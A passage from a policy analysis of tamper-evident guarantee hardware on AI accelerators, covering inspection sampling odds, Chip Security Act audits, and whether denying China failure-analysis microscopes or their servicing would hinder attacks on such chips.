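The figures assume that inspectors always recognise tampering. If they noticed it only half the time, examining 1 percent of the chips would have a 39 percent chance of catching an owner who had altered 100 of them. Petrie and Aarne point out that a dishonest owner could also report altered chips as lost, so the number of missing chips needs a limit too.

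Inspections offer little protection against theft of a model from a single chip, and none on chips that inspectors never see, such as a smuggled accelerator in a Chinese military data centre, which has no registered owner to visit. Tamper evidence also deters only owners who care about being caught. Petrie and Aarne therefore regard it as sufficient for verifying how chips have been used, but where owners might openly break their promises about future use, they want an enclosure that disables the chip.

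The audits in the Chip Security Act would fall short of this model. Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring random ones, which would give owners time to hide altered chips. The objection is sound, although the Commerce Department could still make the audits unannounced.

Inspectors would also need failure-analysis instruments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends imaging some finished devices in great detail to confirm that they match the agreed design. China would want to inspect American chips this way before trusting them in a treaty, and its laboratories could do so. This ability threatens export controls, but it would also make it easier for Beijing to accept a verification agreement.

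### What denying new instruments would achieve

China already has the few good instruments needed to attack a handful of chips, though there is some doubt about nanoprobers. A ban on new sales would therefore constrain such an attack only as the existing instruments wear out or become obsolete.

Refusing to service the instruments would probably work faster than refusing to sell new ones. Emitters are easy to stockpile, but they do not help if a high-voltage supply fails or the manufacturer's engineers need to realign a column. The Match Act shows how hard it is to agree on a service ban. According to Eastland, an earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted chipmaking tools in China, but the current one only requires them to get US permission. Eastland mentions lithography scanners, not laboratory microscopes. Even under a service ban, a state laboratory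 may be able to hire a former service engineer.

Denying China these tools would do more to hinder an attack on thousands of chips. Such an attack would take dozens of dual-beams with circuit-edit gases and software that repeats the same work without an operator. The gases and software are the weakest areas of CIQTEK's DB550. A laboratory could take over instruments from universities, but it would also need the people who operate them.

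New process nodes may gradually make today's instruments less useful. Gate-all-around transistors are easier to damage with probes, and Intel's 18A process puts power wiring on the back of the chip, in the path of the infrared light that engineers now shine through the silicon. A laboratory that could not buy newer tools would be less able to analyze these chips. But the guarantee processor could be a separate chip on an older process. That chip would be cheaper to make and easier for auditors to image, though also easier to attack with the instruments China already has.

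Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If one started in early 2027, that would be between late 2030 and late 2034. Most microscopes that China imports in 2026 should still work then, but they would be four to eight years old and used on newer chips. Restrictions on microscope exports to China would act slowly, but they could start to have an effect at about the time the new accelerators displace older ones, unless Chinese manufacturers have caught up by then.
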